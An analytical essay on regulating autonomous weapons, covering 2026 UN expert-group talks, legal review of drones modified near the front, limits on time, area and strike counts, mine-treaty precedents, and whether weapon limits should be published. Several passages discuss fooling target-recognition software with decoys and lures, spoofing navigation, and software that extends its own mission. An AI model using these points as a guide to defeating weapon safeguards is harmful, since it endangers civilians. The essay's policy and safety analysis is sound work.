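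By 2 September 2026, delegates were arguing about the word "substantial", according to the United Nations' machine transcript. Mexico shared concerns that Belgium and others had raised about it. The United Kingdom proposed "material impact", saying that lawyers who review weapons are more familiar with a standard of materiality, and Mozambique thought "material" might be clearer.

Lawyers usually call even a small fact material if it could change a decision, whereas "substantial" suggests size. Suppose a software update doubles the drone's rate of wrong strikes from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent. A government could argue that an increase of a tenth of a percentage point is insubstantial, but it would struggle more to argue that the increase is immaterial, since a reviewer might have withheld approval at the higher rate. The British word, "material", therefore looks stricter, though it also lets the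 reviewing state decide what would have changed its own mind.

Such an increase is hard to detect, however it is described. Testers would need about 23,500 trials of each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that the rate had doubled, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. In practice, reviewers will judge many updates by which part of the weapon changed, because they cannot measure the impact.

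Some delegations wanted to delete the clause. Ukraine, which probably modifies drones faster than any other member, opposed this. It called the clause an important safeguard against misuse and rejected the argument that the duty to review new weapons already covered modified ones. Spain, Peru and Panama also wanted to keep it. Utrecht University and the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security suggested that reviews should ensure "continued" compliance, to make clear that the duty lasts as long as the weapon is in service.

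The clause appears to have survived into the revised draft, because Peru said the next day that it was important to preserve review of modified systems, according to the United Nations transcript. India said the measures in paragraph 37, which now included legal reviews, needed more discussion. Another United Nations transcript shows that on 4 September, hours before the group adopted its report, Türkiye said each state would conduct the paragraph 37 reviews according to its own obligations. Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I, so on its reading the text gives it no new duty to conduct reviews. These statements don't show which adjective the adopted report uses.

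The choice of word remains open while the expert group works on an instrument over the next two years. Two years is about 17 six-week cycles, so a list of technologies that require a fresh review would be out of date before anyone signed the instrument. A general test based on a change's impact should last longer.

The clause applies only when someone changes the weapon, whichever adjective the instrument uses. If the enemy moves its troops into civilian lorries, or farmers start driving tractors that look like armoured vehicles, an unmodified drone becomes more dangerous to civilians without triggering a review. The commander must still take precautions before each attack, but has to notice the change without the reviewers' help. If the clause also covered changes in the expected circumstances of use, it would close this gap but require more frequent reviews.

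### Drones that change near the front

The clause also depends on reviewers knowing when a weapon has changed. That is fairly easy when modified weapons leave a factory in numbered batches, but in Ukraine, units and small workshops fit new radios and cameras and load new software close to the front.

West and colleagues support rapid adaptation but warn that units that modify their own drones may skip quality checks, and that units working with different engineers may end up with drones that no longer work together. Australian doctrine lets soldiers change their tactics on their own initiative but not their equipment, so they propose a specialist support group that would modify equipment for the whole force. They also call for rules like those that govern mechanical modifications to army vehicles.

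On 15 April 2026 the ICRC brought legal advisers, soldiers and technical experts together in Kyiv to discuss legal review when development and modification are decentralised. HLS PILAC (2026), Harvard Law School's programme on international law and armed conflict, reports that participants discussed the growing role of non-traditional makers and how a review can remain effective when engineers keep updating a system and never deliver a finished one. Dustin Lewis, the programme's research director, argued that human decision-makers must still carry out the legal obligations, and that lawyers should spell out how to do so for each one. The account includes no agreed answers.

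Article 36 places the duty of review on the state, so a drone that six people modified in a garage is still subject to review. But reviewers may not hear about the change. Requiring a number and a central register entry for every new software version would take little effort and would at least let them see how many versions are flying.

Software that learns makes it harder for legal reviews to keep up. At present, engineers usually collect new images after a mission, retrain the software and load the new version before the next mission. West and colleagues consider adaptation during combat unrealistic with current technology. Updating between missions allows testing before launch, but each new version also resets the count of clean trials. Completing 3,000 trials in 48 hours would mean running one every 58 seconds, which is feasible only in a simulator.

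Retraining can also introduce errors, as the partly filled image library did in the radar experiments. A patch that trains the drone to recognize a new Russian camouflage pattern could change how it classifies a tractor under a tarpaulin.

A weapon that kept learning after launch would give reviewers no fixed version to assess. Under the December draft, states should ensure that a weapon cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning, which addresses part of this problem. But if "mission parameters" means the area, the time limit and the types of target, the way a drone recognises tanks could change during the flight without breaking the rule, because the permitted target type would still be "tanks". In its statement of 4 September, Türkiye also interpreted what appears to be the successor to this provision narrowly,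 as allowing a weapon to act autonomously within parameters that a human has already authorised, including for navigation and self-protection.

### Keeping an approval current

Armies can narrow the gap between adaptation and review without abandoning review. The main proposals deal with different kinds of change.

A reviewer could approve a range of configurations in advance, such as any of five radios and any confidence threshold above 90 per cent for the drone. West and colleagues want to let authorised units make bounded software changes of this kind without breaching certification rules. They point out that electronic warfare aircraft already receive updated libraries of enemy radar signals in or near the combat zone. Without such freedom, they write, a drone jammer that works only on pre-approved frequencies becomes useless when enemy drones move to another band. The US Food and Drug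 Administration takes a similar approach to medical devices that use AI. Under guidance finalised in December 2024, a maker can seek approval for planned updates along with the device.

Advance approval covers only the changes the reviewer foresaw. It doesn't help if enemy soldiers abandon their armoured vehicles for civilian lorries, because no approved setting can distinguish those lorries from a farmer's. Advance approval also adds to the testing. Five radios, four cameras and three versions of the software make 60 combinations, and testers can skip most of them only if they have good reason to think the parts do not affect one another.

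Another proposal is to freeze the software that recognises and attacks targets but let units change everything else. This would suit many of the modifications in Ukraine, since a new radio, for example, usually doesn't affect the target profile. But other parts can affect targeting indirectly. A bigger battery lets the drone search a larger area, and a stronger motor may let it fly higher, where it would view vehicles from an angle missing from its training images. A change in viewing angle badly hurt accuracy in the radar experiments. The expert group's clause refers to anticipated effects, so it would cover such modifications if someone reported them.

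A freeze also keeps the weapon the same while the enemy adapts. In 1939 Germany laid mines that exploded when a ship's steel hull disturbed the Earth's magnetic field. The British recovered one intact that November and within months were fitting ships with electric cables that cancelled out most of the disturbance. The mines still worked, but they now mainly endangered ships without cables, whether naval or civilian. Similarly, if the enemy learns to hide its tanks from a frozen drone, a growing share of the vehicles the drone still identifies as targets may be ones it was never meant to hit.

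Automated retesting checks changes the army itself makes to the software. Each new version runs overnight against a stored set of scenes, and engineers reject it if it does worse than the last one. This would catch a patch that made the software confuse tractors with tanks, if the set included tractors. It would miss a new enemy trick, because the set contains only known tricks.

West and colleagues are more optimistic about retraining, arguing that the US Marines who walked past a detector would not have succeeded as well on later days if engineers had retrained it on the first day's failures. The Go experiments are a reason for caution, because new attackers could still beat KataGo after it had trained on the ring trick. Retraining would probably have stopped the cardboard box, but the Marines had found at least three ways past the detector on the first day and might well have found another.

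Under continuous review, lawyers, testers and units would stay in contact for as long as the weapon is in service and would receive records of its strikes. Utrecht University and the Asia-Pacific institute suggested to the expert group that states keep operational logs detailed enough to reconstruct how a weapon functioned. They proposed the logs for investigations, but reviewers could also use them to spot a rise in mistaken strikes. Unlike the other proposals, continuous review can reveal a change in enemy or civilian behaviour that nobody predicted.

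Strike records would reveal a problem only after some harm has occurred. If the army learns what the drone hit in only a quarter of its strikes, the first wrong strike it records will be, on average, the fourth to happen. The records will also be poorest where the army most needs them. A drone that selects its own target because jamming has cut its link sends back no video of the strike.

Reviewers could also put an end date on each approval. If an army accepts a 10 per cent chance that conditions have changed, and conditions last 42 days on average, the approval should lapse after about four days. If only one change in five matters legally, the approval can last about three weeks. Before renewing it, somebody would check a short list of questions, such as whether enemy troops have started using different vehicles and whether refugees have taken a new route. An army under pressure might renew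 approvals without the checks, although a missed check would at least leave a record.

The narrower the target profile, the longer a legal approval can last. An approval to strike only tanks depends on how tanks and the vehicles around them look, which changes fairly slowly, and on who else is nearby, which the commander has to check before each flight. An approval to strike supply lorries also depends on which lorries the enemy is using, which can change from month to month.

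## Limits on time, area and number of strikes

Limits on exposure cap how long a weapon may act, over what area and with how many strikes, so that an out-of-date approval can do less harm before somebody reviews it. Limits on conditions, such as "no dust" or "no civilians", instead restrict the circumstances in which the weapon may act.

Exposure limits are the best answer that defenders of operating envelopes have, because they work without anyone predicting what will go wrong. A rule against firing in dust helps only if somebody foresaw that dust matters and the drone can detect it. A drone with one warhead can hit at most one wrong thing, whether the cause is dust, a heater under a tarpaulin, a faulty software update or something nobody has thought of. Similarly, an electrician can choose a household fuse without knowing which appliance will fail, because the choice depends only on how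 much current the wiring can take.

A cap on strikes does not make mistakes less likely, since a drone limited to one strike per flight can hit the wrong target every time without exceeding its limit. Nor does it limit the harm from each strike. In February 1991 two American bombs killed more than 400 people in the Amiriyah air-raid shelter in Baghdad. Capping the harm also requires a limit on warhead size, which was not among the measures in the December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS.

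### Why fewer possible strikes make the legal decision easier

The ICRC's demand that users assess every possible strike before activation leads to similar limits, because the number of possible strikes grows quickly without them. If the vehicle-hunting drone has one warhead and ten objects in its box could trigger it, the commander has ten possible strikes to consider, or a hundred if there are a hundred objects. If the weapon can strike eight times, it could hit about 200 billion combinations of eight objects from that hundred.

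That last figure overstates the commander's task. The ICRC treats each strike as a separate attack, so the commander could in principle judge the hundred objects one by one. But the strikes affect one another, since the first may bring an ambulance or send families onto the road. Longer missions add to the problem because some of the objects that could trigger the weapon in its fifth hour are not in the box at launch. The commander can plan a ten-minute mission from a recent list of what is there, but for a six-hour mission must mostly forecast what will be there.

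Short missions also narrow a legal dispute from the last week of the expert group's talks. Under one proposal, people could control a weapon indirectly, provided they determined from the anticipated effects that its use would comply with the law. According to a United Nations transcript, Norway took this to suggest that a judgment before activation is enough. It objected that Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires constant care, and so a new assessment when circumstances change. Once a drone has lost its link, nobody can act on a new assessment. But less can change in ten minutes than in six hours, so the first judgment is more likely to remain sound on a short mission.

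### What enforces each limit

The drafts in Geneva listed limits on time, area, strikes and target types together, but these limits depend on very different mechanisms.

| Limit | What enforces it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Number of strikes | The warheads on board | The army launches more weapons |
| Time in the air | Fuel or battery | The drone lands and waits |
| Time armed | A clock | A design fault, or software that can extend the limit |
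| Area | Navigation | Spoofing, drift, or a wrong match with the map |
| Type of target | Recognition software | Decoys, unfamiliar ground or unfamiliar vehicles |

No enemy signal can add warheads or fuel to a drone. A time limit is nearly as safe, because the drone can keep time with its own clock. The limits set by warheads, fuel and time therefore hold even if all the drone's information about its surroundings is wrong.

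Fuel is a weak time limit because it restricts only flying time. Both armies in Ukraine have landed small drones beside roads to wait with their cameras on until a vehicle passes. People control those drones, but an autonomous weapon could do the same, and its battery might last for many hours with the motors off. Such a weapon therefore needs a timer that disarms it.

An area limit is only as reliable as the drone's knowledge of its own position. If jamming and spoofing defeat the limit entirely, a drone that flies on for ten minutes at 100 kilometres an hour can end up anywhere within about 17 kilometres of where the limit failed. A following wind of 30 kilometres an hour would carry it another five. Even without wind, the circle it could reach covers about 870 square kilometres, 35 times the area of its five-kilometre box.

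The drone cannot search that whole circle. With a view 500 metres wide, it can search a strip of about eight square kilometres before its time runs out, although the commander does not know which strip. The time limit therefore serves as a backup to the area limit. An army can also launch only from places with no town or friendly unit within 22 kilometres, the farthest the drone can fly in that wind, so that it cannot reach them even if its navigation fails. This is practical at sea or in a desert, but seldom in a farming region with a village every few kilometres.

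Unlike limits on time, area and number of strikes, a limit on target types restricts only what the weapon is meant to hit, so it fails whenever the recognition software fails. The number of warheads caps how often the weapon can strike even if it misidentifies its targets. A limit on target types still matters a great deal for the law, since a weapon that attacks only tanks raises fewer questions about whether a target's status has changed than one that attacks lorries.

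### Ten minutes against six hours

Two drones searching the same box illustrate the difference. Each flies at 100 kilometres an hour, scans a strip 500 metres wide, examines ten objects a minute and misclassifies one harmless object in a thousand as a target. Civilians enter the box once every two hours on average. The first drone searches for ten minutes with one warhead, and the second searches for six hours with eight small missiles.

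| | Ten minutes, one strike | Six hours, eight strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Ground that passes under the camera | 8 km² | 300 km² |
| Distance it can fly if its area limit fails | 17 km | 600 km |
| Chance that a civilian enters the box | 8% | 95% |
| Chance of mistaking at least one object for a target | 10% | 97% |
| Most wrong strikes possible | 1 | 8 |

The 97 per cent figure is probably too high, because the calculation treats the 3,600 examinations as independent. The second drone crosses its 25-square-kilometre box twelve times in six hours, and if it judges a parked tractor correctly on the first pass, it may well judge it correctly on the next. The figure is more realistic for a road where new lorries arrive all day.

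The table's comparison is also unfair to the long mission because the second drone does far more searching. An army would need 36 missions with the first type to match that coverage. Each has an 8 per cent chance of a civilian entry, so the chance of at least one across all 36 is 95 per cent, the same as for the long mission, and the average number of entries is three either way. The maximum number of wrong strikes rises from eight to 36, because the army has launched 36 warheads.

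So splitting a search into short flights gives people a chance to check the box again between flights, but it does not reduce the number of encounters with civilians. If the commander checks the box just before each launch, the commander's information is on average five minutes old during a short mission, compared with three hours during the long one. The commander can also learn what one drone hit before launching the next. Norway relied on this reasoning when it argued that limiting strikes "before some kind of reauthorization is required" keeps a weapon's results in line with what the commander intended. An army that launched the 36 drones on a timetable, without anyone checking the box between launches, would lose most of the benefit.

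### A thousand short missions

Armies in Ukraine fly so many drones that 36 flights is a small total. If an army flies 1,000 ten-minute missions, each with an 8 per cent chance of a civilian entering, it should expect entries on about 80 of them. If one entry in fifty puts civilians in danger without the drone detecting it, as in the earlier example, the army should expect one or two dangerous entries. Even if commanders correctly judged each flight to be low-risk, the campaign would still be likely to endanger someone.

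These entries would at least be separate accidents, at different times and places. A shared flaw, of the kind Scharre warned about, can affect many drones together. If all 1,000 run the same recognition software, and the enemy finds a decoy that fools it or a new version mistakes a common tractor for a tank, the drones could strike wrongly wherever that decoy or tractor appears. The warhead count would then allow up to 1,000 wrong strikes, too many for it to be a useful limit.

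In that case, the number of wrong strikes is at most the launches per hour, times the hours until the army stops launching, times the strikes each drone can make. If the army launches 20 one-strike drones an hour and reports take six hours to reach someone who can stop the launches, up to 120 strikes could be wrong. Cutting launches to five an hour would reduce that maximum to 30. Keeping 20 launches an hour but getting the reports back within an hour would reduce it to 20.

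An army could therefore limit how many weapons with the same software are active at once, or launch the first fifty and wait for the results. Where jamming has cut the drones' links, the army would need reconnaissance to find out what the first fifty hit. It is unclear whether the Geneva drafts would have required any of this. The December text mentions "the scale of the operation" and the number of engagements that autonomous weapons "can undertake autonomously", but a government could apply those words to each drone separately.

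### What timed mines show

The 1907 Hague Convention on submarine mines set exposure limits long before anyone used the term "autonomous weapon". It forbids drifting contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour of leaving the control of the person who laid them. It also requires moored mines to become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes once they have missed. Together, these rules limit how long a weapon can operate, where, and how many attempts it can make.

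Land mines provide a better record of how well such limits work. The amended mines protocol of 1996 requires two mechanisms in every anti-personnel mine scattered by artillery or aircraft. The first is a timer that blows the mine up, and no more than one mine in ten may fail to destroy itself within 30 days. The second is self-deactivation, in which the mine permanently loses something it needs to work, usually battery power. Together they must meet the limit discussed earlier, of no more than one working mine in a thousand after 120 days. If the two mechanisms fail independently, self-deactivation can fail in no more than one mine in a hundred (0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001).

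It is pessimistic to assume that the timer and battery fail independently. If the battery dies early, the timer stops and the mine does not self-destruct, but the fuse also loses power, so the mine is inert. This fail-safe design is the reason to trust a battery more than a timer.

Tests may overstate how reliably weapons keep to these limits. In 2004 the US State Department said that its self-destructing mines had never failed, in rigorous testing, to destroy themselves or become inert within a set time. *Military Operations* (2002), a review by the US General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, had reported on their use in the 1991 Gulf War. American forces scattered about 118,000 such mines. The army estimated that one in 10,000 would remain live past its time, or about 12 in all. A contractor clearing one of seven sectors of the Kuwaiti battlefield found well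 over a thousand that had not destroyed themselves.

The two figures measure different things. The number of mines found in that sector of Kuwait does not give a failure rate, because many of the mines had probably gone inert as their batteries ran down, and nobody recorded how many had landed there. Clearance teams still had to treat every mine as live, since a dead one looks the same as a working one.

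The Israeli M85 cluster bomblet has a fuse meant to destroy it if it fails to explode on impact, and in its maker's tests the failure rate was well below 1 per cent. *M85* (Norwegian People's Aid and partners, 2007) surveyed strikes in southern Lebanon after the 2006 war and found that about 10 per cent of the bomblets had failed. No enemy was trying to defeat either the mines or the bomblets. Soft ground, awkward landings, age and rough handling were enough to make them perform worse in the field than in tests.

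One lesson designers can take from this record is to make the limit depend on something that runs out. The drone's warhead could have its own small battery that powers the fuse for only 15 minutes after the commander arms it, so that a crashed or spoofed drone cannot explode the next day. For area, the only obvious equivalent is the range that the fuel allows. The other lesson is that even a small failure rate leaves many failures among a large number of weapons. Even if the Gulf War mines had met the later standard of one failure in a thousand, about 118 would still have been working after 120 days.

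A timer also does not protect people who enter a minefield before it expires. If one civilian a year crosses the field on average, the chance that somebody crosses while the mines are live is about one in 2,200 for a four-hour timer, one of the settings on American mines. It is 4 per cent for 15 days and 8 per cent for 30. These risks are much lower than those from mines that stay live for decades, but most states did not think the improvement sufficient. At the negotiations on the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, they refused an American request to exempt self-destructing mines packed together with anti-tank mines.

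The ICRC cites this history in support of new rules, pointing out that states moved from restricting mines to banning them entirely. Defenders of exposure limits can reply that a mine reacts to footsteps and cannot distinguish soldiers from children, so a timer was its only safeguard, whereas a drone that hunts tanks is also limited by its target profile. The mine record therefore shows that a timer without other safeguards greatly reduces harm but still leaves more than most governments will accept.

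### How the wording changed from 2021 to 2026

In May 2021, the ICRC asked states to restrict the types of target autonomous weapons may attack, the situations in which they are used, and the duration, geographical scope and scale of their use. It also asked states to ensure that people could supervise a weapon and deactivate it in time. Its later position paper adds self-destruction or self-neutralisation where necessary. Neither version gives a limit in minutes or square kilometres.

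The expert group adopted part of this list in 2023, when it concluded that states should limit targets, duration, scope and scale "when necessary". Its December 2025 draft went further and would have required states to ensure that users could anticipate and control a weapon's effects, including by restricting the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and number of engagements. It would also have required timely deactivation, a self-destruct or similar mechanism, or both. A separate clause would have confined these weapons to "a defined perimeter" and to "military objects" to reduce the likelihood of harm to civilians.

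A perimeter is not necessarily stricter than a geographical scope, because a commander could define one around a whole province. The other half of the clause mattered more, because the ICRC understood it as the limit to military objectives by nature. The July 2026 version dropped that limit and appears to have dropped the perimeter too, since its list had four measures instead of five. The remaining measures were fairly specific. Human Rights Watch (2026) listed restrictions on scale, target type, time, space and number of engagements among the elements of the draft that states should keep.

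In the last week of talks, the chair proposed a draft that no longer mentioned the number of engagements. The United Nations transcript suggests that some saw this wording as duplicating "scale". The ICRC, Norway and Nigeria asked to restore it, and the ICRC mentioned similar requests that morning from Portugal, Ireland and Egypt. Norway accepted that "scale" covered the point but wanted the guidance to be as concrete as possible. Nigeria called the limit an important safeguard and said that deleting it would upset the balance of the package.

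They were defending modest requirements. The ICRC pointed out that the measures set no maximum area or duration, so both the ten-minute drone and the six-hour drone could satisfy them. It also noted that the clause on limits used the word "can", so a user must be able to restrict the weapon but need not do so. A drone with a timer that its army never sets would comply. Bangladesh worried that "can limit" and similar phrases would make essential safeguards optional.

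The group adopted its report on 4 September, and delegates discussed the result a week later, according to another United Nations transcript. Norway said the report lists only some of the measures relevant to keeping human control. The ICRC called it a missed opportunity because it restates general principles without turning them into specific guidance for people who develop and use these weapons. None of these speakers quoted the adopted wording on time, area and strikes, so their statements do not show how much of the December list remained in the report.

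A week after the report was adopted, France and Norway both said it was missing limits on how far a weapon could change its own mission parameters. Türkiye had still been interpreting a clause on such limits hours before the adoption. Ireland said the report had also lost the review of modified weapons, which several states had defended two days before adoption.

The missing clause is especially important for limits on time, area and number of strikes. If software can extend its own search from ten minutes to an hour when it finds no target, the weapon carries out a different mission from the one the commander assessed. Fuel capacity or having only one warhead would still limit the weapon, but a limit set only in software needs a rule about who may change it.

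### What armies would give up

The military objections to short missions are that they reduce range, persistence and surprise. A drone limited to ten minutes can reach only 17 kilometres if the clock starts at launch. An army can partly avoid this by flying the drone to the box with its targeting software off and starting the clock when it arrives and begins to search.

This solution still limits how long the drone searches, but it lets the commander's information go out of date. The drone takes an hour to reach a box 100 kilometres away, so by the end of a ten-minute search the information is 70 minutes old. If a civilian enters the box every two hours on average, there is a 44 per cent chance that at least one has entered since launch. If the drone loses its satellite signal on the way, its inertial system may also be off by kilometres when the search begins. Somebody would have to check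 the box again and still be able to call the drone off, which requires a long-range link.

The US Navy faced a version of this problem with its anti-ship Tomahawk missile in the 1980s. The missile took half an hour to fly its range of about 450 kilometres, and a warship at 30 knots could move 28 kilometres in that time. The missile then had to search for its target, perhaps among merchant ships. The navy withdrew it in the 1990s, partly because it was hard to know from so far away what else the missile might find.

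A long-loitering weapon is harder to replace with a series of short-lived ones. Israel's Harpy drone circles for hours waiting for a radar to transmit, and much of its value lies in keeping the radar silent. If a drone could circle for only ten minutes, the radar crew could switch off for ten minutes and then resume work. Covering six hours would take 36 such drones in relay, and a gap of a few minutes between two of them might be enough for the crew to fire.

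Short searches also find fewer targets. If there is one enemy vehicle for every 50 square kilometres, a drone that examines eight square kilometres will find a target on about one flight in six, and the army loses or recovers the drone on the other five. Fewer flights fail if reconnaissance has already located the vehicle, because the drone then searches only the ground around the last sighting. Exposure limits therefore shift work from the weapon to the people and sensors that find targets. Armies with many reconnaissance drones can do this work more easily than armies with few.

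Some weapons work only by waiting for a target. The American Captor mine, a torpedo in a capsule on the seabed, could listen for submarines for months, and an enemy who did not know it was there had no reason to avoid the area. A time limit of a few hours would rule out such a weapon, and extending the limit to a few months would leave it almost unrestricted. Its owners could keep it dormant until a commander sent a signal, but radio does not travel far underwater, and an acoustic signal might give the position away.

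These limits restrict defensive guns the least. A ship's gun can fire only at what comes within a kilometre or two, so its range already limits the area. Its crew cannot set a ten-minute time limit, because an attack may come at any point in the watch, and this is a good reason not to specify a number of minutes in a general rule. Singapore objected in the expert group to a proposal that people must "retain the capacity to give effect" to their judgment throughout a weapon's operation, saying that nobody could intervene meaningfully in the seconds available to an air-defence system. It was not objecting to limits on exposure. Norway answered that the proposal did not require constant control, only that people could apply a judgment to the system whenever the law required one. For a gun, that could mean switching off automatic mode between attacks.

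### The states that reject binding limits

In the last week, most of the governments that resist binding rules disputed the legal status of limits on time and area, but few argued that the limits are a bad idea. Israel wanted states to apply the measures "where appropriate" and proposed presenting the limits as examples, because it sees them as practical tools and thinks existing law sufficient. It said that South Korea, the United States and several others understood the list in a similar way. Canada did not regard the measures as existing obligations, or think that a state must apply all of them together. Pakistan replied that states could not choose among the measures at their convenience, though it would accept wording that made them neither mandatory nor optional.

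Türkiye went further than Israel or Canada. According to the United Nations transcript, it said on the day of adoption that the group's work should be neither a step towards a binding instrument nor the basis for one. India supported further talks but warned against stigmatising new technology and asked others to remember that states face different security conditions. Singapore also wanted binding rules in principle, but argued that a treaty would hardly be effective if the states with the most capable weapons stayed outside it.

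The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments at the November 2026 review conference, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak outcome to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia.

Singapore's argument has some force for limits on exposure, because if only one army accepts them, its enemy can wait until the drones' time runs out before using its radar. The argument has less force when it comes to civilians in the area, because each limit lowers their risk whether or not the other side adopts one. Each side's legal duties also still apply when the enemy ignores its own.

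The two camps disagree mainly about what the law already requires. The ICRC says that these measures follow from existing duties and reflect how armed forces use weapons now. If that is right, a binding rule would change little for those forces at first, because they already restrict where and for how long their autonomous weapons operate, but it would prevent them from loosening those restrictions later. The freedom to do so matters most to states that expect long distances, heavy jamming or a shortage of soldiers, which have the strongest reason to send their weapons out for six hours instead of ten minutes.

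## Publishing a weapon's limits or keeping them secret

A binding limit on time, area or strikes does little good if nobody outside the army can tell whether the army keeps to it. Suppose the vehicle-hunting drone destroys a farm lorry in a village. If the army has announced that the drone attacks only tanks and never searches villages, an investigator can conclude that it malfunctioned or that somebody broke the rules. Without the announcement, the investigator has no stated limit to judge the strike against. But enemy tank crews can read the announcement too, and will learn that they can avoid the drone by parking in villages.

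An army can reduce this conflict by telling some people more than others.

| Who is told | What they would use it for | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Operators and commanders | Deciding whether to launch | The whole envelope, with known failures and enemy tricks |
| Allied forces | Keeping clear, and reviewing the weapon if they buy it | Areas and times of use, and which allied vehicles resemble targets |
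| An international body | Checking that the army keeps to its limits | The limits, test results, software versions and strike records |
| The public, including civilians nearby | Avoiding danger and judging the army | Where the danger is, how long it lasts and what the weapon attacks |

Civilians need the least technical detail. A farmer doesn't need to know a drone's confidence threshold, but does need to know that it will be targeting tracked vehicles in the valley until dusk. The same warning would be just as useful to a tank crew there.

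### Kerckhoffs's principle

Military cryptographers met a similar problem in the nineteenth century, because the enemy could capture any cipher machine or codebook in the field. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should not depend on secrecy and should cause no trouble if the enemy stole it. The mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened this to "the enemy knows the system" (Pavlovic, 2011, *Gaming security by obscurity*).

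The principle confines secrecy to the key, a short string of digits that the sender and receiver share. A 128-bit key has about 3 × 10^38 possible values, so a computer that tried a trillion a second would need about ten billion billion years to try them all. If a spy steals the key, the army issues a new one and keeps the cipher.

Kerckhoffs's principle allows some secrecy. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) distinguishes between secrecy as the main protection, which the principle warns against, and secrecy as one measure among many. An army can therefore design its drone on the assumption that the enemy has the plans and still keep them secret.

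Some security researchers go further and argue that openness makes a system safer, because honest outsiders find flaws and report them. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (Park and Park, 2026) models this argument mathematically. In the model, honest and malicious hackers choose which systems to search for flaws, and closed systems take more effort to examine. Each hacker's chance of finding a flaw first depends on skill relative to everyone else searching the same system. If five honest hackers and one malicious one are equally skilled, an honest hacker finds the flaw first five times in six. Malicious hackers usually gain more from a flaw, so they are more willing to make the extra effort to examine a closed system. If secrecy drives away four of the honest hackers but not the malicious one, the remaining honest hacker finds the flaw first only half the time.

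The argument applies poorly to weapons. The model assumes a substantial number of potential hackers, but few honest outsiders have the means to examine a military drone. The proof also requires that some honest hackers can examine an open system at no cost, which is unrealistic for a weapon. Finding a flaw first counts as a win in the model because the owner can then fix it, which was not true of KataGo's ring weakness. An army can get much of the benefit of openness by paying its own red team and keeping the findings private.

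### Whether a target recogniser can have a key

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a machine learning paper, recommends assuming that an attacker knows everything about a defence except perhaps a small secret. The defender should be able to replace that secret easily, and an attacker who queries the system should not be able to extract it. The paper accepts random numbers drawn afresh each time the system runs, but rejects a fixed random number added to every output, because an attacker can work it out by comparing the actual output with the expected one.

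The drone's recognition software fails both tests. Replacing it means retraining, retesting and perhaps a new legal review. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018) points out that someone who holds a device can reverse-engineer its software and recover the model. The paper also describes defences that hide the internal signals an attacker would use to search for weaknesses. An attacker can get round these defences by building an input that fools a different model and trying it on the protected one.

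Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018), in *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, propose an image classifier with a secret block that serves as a key. The attacker may know the design and the training data and may see the classifier's answer to every image, but has no direct access to the block. That assumption is reasonable for a server in a locked room, but a drone carries the block to the enemy, who may capture it.

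The army could give every drone a different key, so that a captured one reveals only its own. This may protect the others against a pattern computed to fool one version of the software. Separate keys would do little against a tarpaulin or a heater, which change what the sensor receives whatever the key. The coin toss between two firing rules, described earlier, is a better thing to keep secret, because the army can replace it before every flight.

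For weapons, Kerckhoffs's principle is most useful as a test of whether each limit still holds when the enemy knows it. The limit of one warhead still holds. The box mostly holds, since an enemy who knows its boundaries can avoid it but cannot move it. The target profile fails the test, because an enemy who knows it can build a lure to match.

### How long a secret lasts once weapons are in use

Weapons that fly into enemy territory don't stay secret for long. Suppose one drone in a hundred comes down in good enough condition to examine, independently of the others. The chance that the enemy has no examinable drone after 300 launches is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent. An army launching 20 an hour reaches that number in 15 hours. If only one in a thousand survives, the chance falls to 5 per cent after about six days. A navy that fires ten advanced torpedoes a year would take 30 years to reach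 300 launches.

In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency published details of the V2U, a Russian attack drone then in use around Sumy. The agency said the V2U could search for and select targets by itself, and that its Chinese-made computer was built around an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a processor module on general sale. It found only one satellite navigation receiver and inferred that the drone navigates mainly by comparing camera images with stored ones. These claims come from Russia's enemy, and a list of parts does not show how the drone behaves in combat. The agency did not publish the recognition software, so outsiders cannot tell whether its engineers extracted it.

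Still, the opponent described this weapon as autonomous and had identified its computer and probable means of navigation while it was in use. Designers can delay the next step by encrypting the software or having the drone erase its memory on landing, but a drone that crashes hard may not erase anything.

Outsiders can also use captured drones to check some published limits. Anyone with a wreck can count its warheads and measure its battery, and so check a claim that the drone carries one warhead and flies for half an hour. Claims about its recognition software are much harder to check.

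### What the mine treaties required

States have already agreed to disclose information about naval mines, a weapon that acts without its user. Under the 1907 Hague Convention, a state at war that stops watching its moored contact mines must notify shipowners and governments of the danger zones "as soon as military exigencies permit". Neutral states that lay mines off their own coasts must give notice in advance. After the war, each side must tell the other where it laid moored mines off the other's coast.

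Navies complied unevenly with the duty to give notice of mines. In November 1914 Britain declared the whole North Sea a military area, which warned ships but gave them little information about where the mines were. In early 1984 people working for the United States secretly mined Nicaraguan ports, and the explosions damaged several foreign merchant ships. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1986 that the United States had broken customary law by failing to make known the existence and location of the mines. Giving notice would have revealed the operation, so the United States had a strong reason to break the rule. The ruling also shows that the duty extends beyond the parties to the 1907 treaty.

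On land, the amended mines protocol of 1996 (Amended Protocol II) requires armies to record all minefields. For mines scattered by artillery or aircraft, the record covers the estimated area, number and type of mines, time of laying and self-destruction period. Without delay after active hostilities end, each side must give the other side and the UN Secretary-General its records for areas it no longer controls. The one exception is that a party may withhold the information, as far as its security requires, while either army remains in the other's territory.

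After several wars, such records were incomplete, disputed or handed over late, though the protocol did not bind the parties in all of them. Bosnia's armies handed over thousands of minefield records after the war ended in 1995, but the country's mine action centre estimated that they covered only about 60 per cent of the minefields. In 2021 Armenia gave Azerbaijan maps of about 97,000 mines in one district, and Azerbaijan released 15 Armenian prisoners at the same time. Azerbaijan's president later said that the maps were only about 25 per cent accurate. Neither state had joined the weapons convention. Israel did not give UN peacekeepers its data on the cluster munitions it had fired into Lebanon in 2006 until May 2009, after people in the south had lived among the unexploded bomblets for almost three years. The mines protocol does not cover cluster munitions.

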